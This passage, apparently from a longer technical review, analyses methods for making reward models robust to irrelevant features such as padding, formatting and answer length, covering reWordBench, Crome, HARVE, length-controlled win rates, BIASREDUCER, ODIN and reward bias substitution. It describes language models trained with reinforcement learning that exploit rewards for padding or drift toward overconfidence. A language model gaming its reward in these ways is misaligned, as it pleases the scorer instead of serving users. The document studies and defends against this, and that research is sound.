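In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered RewardBench's questions and answers in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. Some alterations add typing errors or spaces, and one appends an empty truism repeated five times as padding. Another swaps the answer formats in the mathematics problems, where the correct answer always puts the result in a box and the wrong one puts it under a heading. This swap lowered a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so the model had probably relied on the box for some of its success.

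To make scores more stable, the researchers took answers that people had scored and had Llama 3 70B paraphrase each one. If s is the human score, R(y) the model's score for the original answer and R(y′) its score for the paraphrase, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = (R(y) - s)^2 + \alpha\,(R(y) - R(y'))^2$$

They set α to 10. If people scored an answer 3, and the model scores the original 3 and the paraphrase 2.5, the loss is 2.5, all of it from the second term. Adding the paraphrase as another example with a score of 3 would give a loss of only 0.25. The researchers also tried this, and it reduced the effect of alterations less.

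| Part of RewardBench | Ordinary inputs, standard (%) | Ordinary inputs, with penalty (%) | Altered inputs, standard (%) | Altered inputs, with penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

Wu and colleagues measure robustness by how much accuracy drops when the inputs change. The penalty made this drop smaller in all four parts, but the drop can also shrink because the model has become less accurate on ordinary inputs. In Chat, it shrank by 7.4 points, 3.1 of which came from lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. In Safety, the penalised model was less accurate on both ordinary and changed inputs, so the smaller drop is not an improvement.

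The researchers argue that ordinary accuracy overstates how good a standard model is, because the model may have learned quirks of the benchmark. The boxed answers make this a fair point. The penalty itself probably also contributes to the drop in accuracy, because a large α can improve invariance partly by making the model less sensitive to real differences.

More encouragingly, training on paraphrases also helped with other, quite different alterations. In the reasoning part, the average drop they caused shrank from 21.9 to 16.6 points. Oddly, the drop from paraphrasing rose slightly, from 4.9 to 5.5.

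### Changing one attribute at a time

A paraphrase penalty only teaches a model what to ignore, but Crome, the method that Srivastava and colleagues propose, also teaches it which attributes should affect its scores. A language model lists the attributes that make an answer to a particular question good, such as accuracy or clarity, then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The model being trained should score the better version higher.

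To teach the model to ignore irrelevant attributes, Crome places two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie, so the researchers don't have to list those attributes in advance. For example, if making an answer clearer also made it longer, both versions appear again under a question that neither addresses, and the model learns not to favor the longer one there. As in *RRM*, the researchers keep only the informative new pairs.

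The loss adds the usual ranking term for pairs with a winner to a second term for ties:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{winner}} \log \text{sigmoid}(R_w - R_l) \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\text{tie}} \left[\log \text{sigmoid}(R_1 - R_2) + \log \text{sigmoid}(R_2 - R_1)\right]$$

Here R_w and R_l are the scores of the winning and losing answers, and R₁ and R₂ are the scores of the two tied answers. A tied pair contributes a minimum of 0.69 when its scores are equal, and 1.13 when they differ by 2.

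Srivastava and colleagues used three methods to train reward models on the same preference data, starting from a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters. They took the altered inputs from their own reconstruction of *reWordBench*.

| Training | Ordinary inputs (%) | Altered inputs (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.61 | 59.97 | 20.64 |
| Mismatched answers (*RRM*) | 82.53 | 64.68 | 17.85 |
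| One attribute at a time (Crome) | 85.15 | 67.90 | 17.25 |

Both methods also improved accuracy on ordinary inputs, which the paraphrase penalty did not. Much of Crome's gain on altered inputs reflects a better model overall, because the gap between its accuracy on ordinary and altered inputs narrowed by only 3.4 points. The model still loses 17 points when the wording changes, so it is far from robust.

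Ties under unrelated questions gave the highest accuracy on ordinary inputs. On altered inputs, ties made by rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content, while keeping its own style, worked better. Every version with ties beat the version trained only on pairs with a winner, so those pairs alone did not fully teach the model which differences to ignore.

All these methods require retraining. *HARVE* (2026) instead edits a finished reward model. Such a model computes its score by multiplying its internal representation of an answer by a fixed vector. The method uses a small set of good and deceptive answers to find directions in the representation associated with the deceptive ones, then removes those directions from the vector. The paper's abstract reports that this beat fine-tuning across eight reward models and preserved their general ability. The edit could still discard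 useful information if those directions also partly represent quality.

### Turning a padded scenario into training pairs

The researchers tested all four retraining methods only on answers, not on judgments of scenarios, and two of the methods would be awkward to transfer. An empty answer deserves a low score because it is a bad answer, but an empty scenario isn't a bad event. A utility model that gave random letters a very low score would be rating them worse than a broken leg, so the model would need a separate output for text it can't judge. Mismatched answers have no obvious equivalent either, because a scenario isn't a reply to a question.

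One-attribute pairs and the paraphrase penalty transfer more easily. Take two invented scenarios:

- **Wrist:** "A woman fell off her bicycle and broke her wrist."
- **Knee:** "A woman fell off her bicycle and grazed her knee."

There are three possible additions, each 12 words long:

- **Padding:** "It was a Tuesday, and the road had been resurfaced that spring."
- **Harm:** "She was a pianist, and her first solo concert was that evening."
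- **Relief:** "She got help at once, and the bone healed fully in weeks."

These make the following training pairs, with the target probability that the first text describes the worse event.

| First text | Second text | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Wrist | Wrist + padding | 0.5 |
| Wrist + harm | Wrist + padding | 1 |
| Wrist + relief | Wrist + padding | 0 |
| Wrist | Knee + padding | 1 |
| Wrist + padding | Knee | 1 |

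If the data contained only ties between plain and padded texts, a model could fit them by ignoring everything after the first sentence. The pairs with harm and relief prevent this, because the model has to read the additions to find the worse event. The additions are equally long, so their length doesn't show which event is worse. In the last two pairs, the broken wrist is worse than the grazed knee, whichever one is padded.

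A full dataset would need padding at the beginning and in the middle too, or the model might learn to ignore only second sentences. It would also need repeated words and many different topics. People would have to confirm the labels, since some readers might think a newly resurfaced road affects who was to blame for the fall.

The choice of loss also affects how strongly training corrects for padding. Suppose padding lowers the wrist scenario's utility from -2.0 to -2.6. Crome's loss for that tie is 0.74, barely above its minimum of 0.69, so training would do little to correct the error. A squared penalty with α at 10 would add 3.6 to the loss and correct the error much more strongly. With Crome's loss, a model could therefore fit its tie labels well even though padding still changed the results of close comparisons.

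A fair test would use kinds of padding absent from training, along with new additions that do matter. If neither padding nor the missed concert affected the model's scores any longer, the model would have learned to ignore additions in general. It could also overcorrect and treat any addition as a fault, much as the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised longer solutions.

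## Correcting for length, and what the corrections cost

Length usually carries some information about quality, so a correction that stops a scorer from using it can make the scorer less accurate. In the earlier linear model, which gives only a rough estimate, a reward model that measures quality with moderate noise picks the better of two answers about 77% of the time if it can also use length and 75% of the time if it can't. But the correction also stops padding from raising an answer's score. Developers can make such a correction after scoring, inside a finished reward model or during its training.

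### Adjusting the results afterwards

On AlpacaEval, a chatbot can raise its win rate against the reference model by writing more. In 2024, Yann Dubois, Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto introduced a length-controlled version, which leaves the model judge's choices as they are and corrects the win rate. They fit a logistic regression to the choices, which in slightly simplified form is

$$P(\text{judge prefers the chatbot}) = \text{sigmoid}\left(\theta + \varphi \tanh(d/s) + \psi_x\right)$$

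Here θ is the chatbot's general advantage over the reference model, ψₓ is an adjustment for the prompt, d is the length difference between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of such differences. The tanh function levels off, so an enormous difference has little more effect than a large one. The length-controlled win rate is the average probability over all prompts with the middle term set to zero.

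Suppose a chatbot's answers are always one standard deviation longer than the reference model's, with θ = -0.2, φ = 0.8 and no prompt adjustment. The length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, and the chatbot wins 60% of comparisons. Setting the length term to zero lowers its win rate to 45%.

Correcting win rates for length can reverse a ranking. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) trained two versions of Llama-3-8B, one on preferences labelled by GRM, a small reward model, and the other on preferences labelled by GRM with a length penalty subtracted from its scores. The second version's answers were 28% shorter, and its ordinary win rate was lower (40.2% against 47.5%), but its length-controlled win rate was higher (44.5% against 37.5%). The regression used to control for length can't show which win rate is fairer,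 because it removes the whole effect of length, including any credit that longer answers earned by containing more information.

Developers can also correct each score for length. The simplest way is a length penalty. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts that estimate. Shinoda and colleagues tested both methods on RM-Bench, using a penalty of one point per 1,000 characters. In RM-Bench's hard comparisons, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

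| Reward model | Correction | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.7 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| GRM | Length penalty | 84.0 | 51.3 | 68.9 |
| GRM | Calibration | 69.5 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| FsfairX | Calibration | 59.6 | 80.1 | 71.3 |

A model that ignored style would do equally well on easy and hard comparisons. Calibration brings GRM close to that and slightly improves its overall accuracy. It overcorrects FsfairX, which now does much better on hard comparisons, where the correct answer is the plain one, than on easy ones. Judged on the hard comparisons alone, this would look like the best correction in the table.

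Correcting for length can raise ordinary accuracy. On RewardBench, both corrections lowered FsfairX's accuracy by 1.7 points where the longer answer was right but raised it by 7 to 8 points where the shorter one was right. Its overall accuracy rose from 86.7% to about 90%.

### Editing a finished reward model

Fein and colleagues looked for a direction that corresponds to length in a reward model's internal representation of an answer, a long list of numbers h. They averaged the representations of expanded mathematics solutions, subtracted the average for the original solutions, and rescaled the result to a vector p of length one. They then removed the part of every representation that lies along p:

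$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

In most reward models the score is a weighted sum, w·h, so the edit lowers it by (p·h)(w·p). Here p·h measures how strongly an answer registers as long, and w·p measures how much that raises the score. In a made-up example where w·p is 0.5, a long answer with p·h = 4 loses 2 points and a short one with p·h = 1 loses 0.5. If the model penalises length, w·p is negative and the long answer gains points instead. The same edit can therefore correct a model that scores long answers too high or one that scores them too low.

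After the edit, the correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for the old DeBERTa model, which had favoured long solutions. It rose from 0.27 to 0.31 for Skywork-Llama-8B, which had penalised them. Average accuracy over the five reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues conclude that the edit does no significant harm, but their statistical test was designed only to rule out a loss of five points or more.

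They also used the edited models to choose the best of 64 answers. On mathematics problems, the average size of the correlation between length and score among answers to the same question fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of chosen solutions that were correct rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. On AlpacaEval prompts, the correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04, but the researchers built a new length direction, p, from AlpacaEval answers for that test. The result therefore doesn't show that a length direction found in mathematics works equally well elsewhere.

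Shinoda and colleagues edited individual neurons, the units inside the network. Using 500 examples, they found the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with each of five surface features, such as length, bold text and exclamation marks. They fixed each of these neurons at its median value, so it contributed the same amount whether an answer was long or short. This changed fewer than 2% of neurons.

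They report that the method avoids the usual trade-off, but it hardly corrected anything for FsfairX. Accuracy rose from 77.93% to 78.02% when the shorter answer was right, and from 95.14% to 95.25% when the longer one was. The edit fixed about 1,900 of FsfairX's 2.2 million neurons, compared with about 21,000 in the smaller GRM. GRM's accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons rose by 1.9 points. When Llama-3-8B was trained on the edited GRM's preferences, its length-controlled win rate rose from 37.5% to 41.9%, though its answers were no shorter.

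BIASREDUCER, the method of Liu and colleagues, changes only the weights w. It uses preference pairs and controlled rewrites to learn which patterns in h accompany each of seven attributes, including length, confidence and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user). For each attribute it finds a direction C along which h varies with the attribute, and reduces the weights in that direction:

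$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C$$

When λ is 1 and C equals p, this gives the same scores as the edit by Fein and colleagues. BIASREDUCER sets λ for each attribute to the value that changes scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out preferences within a set limit. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly scores vary with them and how much each edit would change the scores, which requires no labels. It can also combine several edits.

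Across five reward models, the combined edits raised average accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench, and from 32.8% to 50.8% on a set of human comparisons in which style and preference conflict. These tests favour models whose judgments are less affected by attractive style, so an overcorrected model could also do well on them. The limit on lost accuracy partly protects against this.

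Training two small language models with an edited reward model gave more direct evidence. Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 285 words, compared with 331 with the original reward model, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated their quality slightly higher (4.5 against 4.3 out of ten). Llama-3.2-3B's answers shrank from 318 words to 291 with no change in rated quality.

### Changing the training

Length balancing removes training pairs until the longer answer wins as often as the shorter one for every length difference. ODIN, a 2024 method, gives the reward model two outputs, trains one to correlate with length and the other not to, and then discards the first.

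Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, tested both methods on the WebGPT comparisons, along with their own adaptive method, which keeps the length output and learns from the prompt how much weight to give it.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Correlation of score with length | Errors when people chose the longer answer (%) | Errors when people chose the shorter answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
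| Standard | 62.2 | 0.51 | 19.5 | 64.2 |
| Length balancing | 59.1 | -0.11 | 44.3 | 37.2 |
| ODIN | 57.9 | -0.07 | 45.1 | 39.1 |
| Adaptive | 63.2 | -0.02 | 30.5 | 46.6 |

Balancing and ODIN removed nearly all of the correlation, but errors more than doubled on pairs where people had chosen the longer answer. Much of that increase was unavoidable, because the standard model had got many of those pairs right by favouring length. Errors on the other pairs fell by 25 to 27 points. Overall accuracy fell by three to four points, which is a better measure of how much the corrections hurt performance.

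Even that drop is a real loss only if the raters' choices were sound. Bu and colleagues treat those choices as correct and argue that some questions call for longer answers. But if the raters sometimes chose an answer just because it was long, a good correction should match fewer of their choices.

The loss of accuracy also varied with the data and the model. On a set of general conversations, balancing cut the correlation from 0.66 to 0.32 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, it lowered accuracy by 6.5 points. With a larger base model, ODIN lost 4.6 points of accuracy, while the correlation fell only from 0.27 to 0.23. The adaptive method was slightly less accurate than standard training in some of these tests, so its gain on WebGPT may not hold generally.

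When Bu and colleagues used the reward models for reinforcement learning, the chatbot trained with the balanced model wrote answers less than half as long as those of the chatbot trained with the standard one. GPT-4o chose the standard chatbot's answers in 45% of comparisons and the balanced chatbot's in 25%. The chatbot trained with the adaptive model beat the standard one by 37% to 28%, with somewhat shorter answers. GPT-4o's bias toward longer answers could partly explain the balanced chatbot's loss, but not the adaptive chatbot's win.

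### When a correction works only on average

A correction can remove the overall correlation between length and score and still make a reward model worse at comparing answers to the same prompt. In the earlier invented example of two questions with two answers each, the reward model scored the shorter answer higher both times, although scores rose with length overall. It gave the 200-word travel plan an 8 and the 400-word plan a 7.

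A straight line fitted to all four answers rises by about 0.013 points per word. Subtracting this trend lowers the shorter travel plan's score by 2.6 points and the longer one's by 5.2. The shorter plan's lead grows from 1 point to 3.6, so the correction has strengthened a preference for short answers as a side effect.

Lamparth and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested the calibration method of Huang and colleagues on five reward models. On AlpacaEval, calibration cut the average size of the overall correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, all four newer reward models then favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. On mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer solutions after calibration.

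They then had each reward model choose the best of many answers. Calibration lowered the length-controlled win rate for two reward models and raised it for two others. One model's accuracy on mathematics fell by 3.6 points. The probe edit did better in the same kind of test, raising the win rate for four of the five models. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so an independent comparison would be useful.

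### Trading one bias for another

A correction that reduces length can still make other features worse. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They classify a correction by comparing language models trained with and without it.

| True quality | Other irrelevant features stay the same | Another irrelevant feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
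| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Suppose a reward model gives one point for each standard deviation of length and one for each standard deviation of expressed confidence. Reinforcement learning raises the score, but a penalty of strength β discourages the language model from moving far from its starting point. If both features follow a bell curve with mean 0 in the starting model's answers, their means after training are

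$$\text{length} = \frac{w_L + \rho\,w_C}{\beta}, \qquad \text{confidence} = \frac{w_C + \rho\,w_L}{\beta}$$

Here w_L and w_C are the reward's weights on length and confidence, and ρ is the correlation between the two features in the starting model's answers. The table uses β = 1 and shows what happens when a developer removes the reward for length by changing w_L from 1 to 0.

| Correlation ρ | Length before | Length after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
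|---|---|---|---|---|
| -0.5 | 0.5 | -0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Length and confidence are plausibly negatively correlated, since hedging takes words. In that case, the correction shortens the answers but doubles the rise in confidence. The reward for confidence is unchanged, but the reward for length no longer partly offsets it by encouraging longer and therefore more hedged answers.

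When the correlation is positive, removing the reward for length also reduces confidence, which is a welcome side effect. The classification doesn't distinguish between these cases, because it counts both increases and decreases in other irrelevant features.

All three rows use the same reward model, so an ordinary reward-model benchmark would give the same results for each. Lamparth and colleagues prove this more generally. They construct four starting models for which every score on a fixed benchmark is identical, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of each answer. Training with the same corrected reward then leads to a different outcome for each model: success, contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection.

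The proof depends on the benchmark's answers coming from a different source than the model developers later train, which is usual for reward-model benchmarks. In the example, substitution also requires the two features to be correlated in the starting model's answers. The result means only that such a benchmark can't rule out substitution, and a given correction may not cause it. To check, developers have to train a model, or select answers, once with the original reward and once with the corrected one, then compare true quality and the other features they care about. They can still miss a change in any feature they didn't measure.

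Lamparth and colleagues also produced the effect in practice by training Llama-3.2-3B with a reward model and subtracting a penalty from the reward for each token. With the strongest penalty, cutting 34 tokens reduced the penalty by 2.7 points.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
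| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

It is less clear that overconfidence caused the loss of accuracy, because confidence rose by only 0.04 while trivia accuracy fell by 15 points. A small model may need some of the words it cut to recall a fact, in which case shortening the answers caused much of the loss directly. The reward model, Skywork-Llama-8B, already penalised long mathematics solutions, so an additional penalty was likely to overcorrect. The experiment used one small language model and one reward model, and a weaker or better-chosen correction might have done less harm.

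Developers could still easily miss such a trade-off. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases of this kind, and none had enough evidence to establish a clean success. Five, including the probe edit, showed true quality falling in at least one setting. Another twelve reported better results after training or selection, but gave too little information about other features to rule out substitution. The researchers recommend testing a correction on at least two starting models and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. The BIASREDUCER training test partly meets this recommendation, since it used two language models and measured sycophancy, which fell along with length.

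### Removing length or only padding

A designer can either remove length's influence altogether or hold content fixed and remove only the influence of padding. To see what removing only padding's influence could gain in the linear model, suppose half of the variation in length comes from useful detail and half from padding, and only the detail is related to quality.

| What the reward model uses | Better answer chosen (%) | Effect of padding |
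|---|---|---|
| Perceived quality | 75 | None |
| Perceived quality and total length | 77 | Raises the score |
| Perceived quality and useful detail | 80 | None |

Separating detail from padding gives the best accuracy and leaves nothing to gain from padding, but it is hard to teach a model to tell them apart. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generate pairs of answers designed to isolate the quality of the content from verbosity, though someone still has to decide which words count as content.

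If the reward model can't make this distinction, the better choice depends on how developers will use the scores. Letting length affect the scores is reasonable for ranking answers that nobody wrote to suit the scorer, because it improves accuracy and padding may be rare. Removing its effect may be worth the loss of two points of accuracy when the scores are used to train a language model, because the model will learn to exploit any reward for padding. The adaptive method of Bu and colleagues is a compromise, since it can still reward padding on prompts where the reward model has learned to value length.

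Lamparth and colleagues suggest varying the strength of a correction to find out why it lowered quality. If the correction was too strong, a weaker version will work, but if it removed useful information, changing its strength generally won't solve the problem.

Holding content fixed is the more natural choice for scenarios, because removing the whole effect of length from their utilities would also remove some of the weight that extra events, such as a second injury, deserve.
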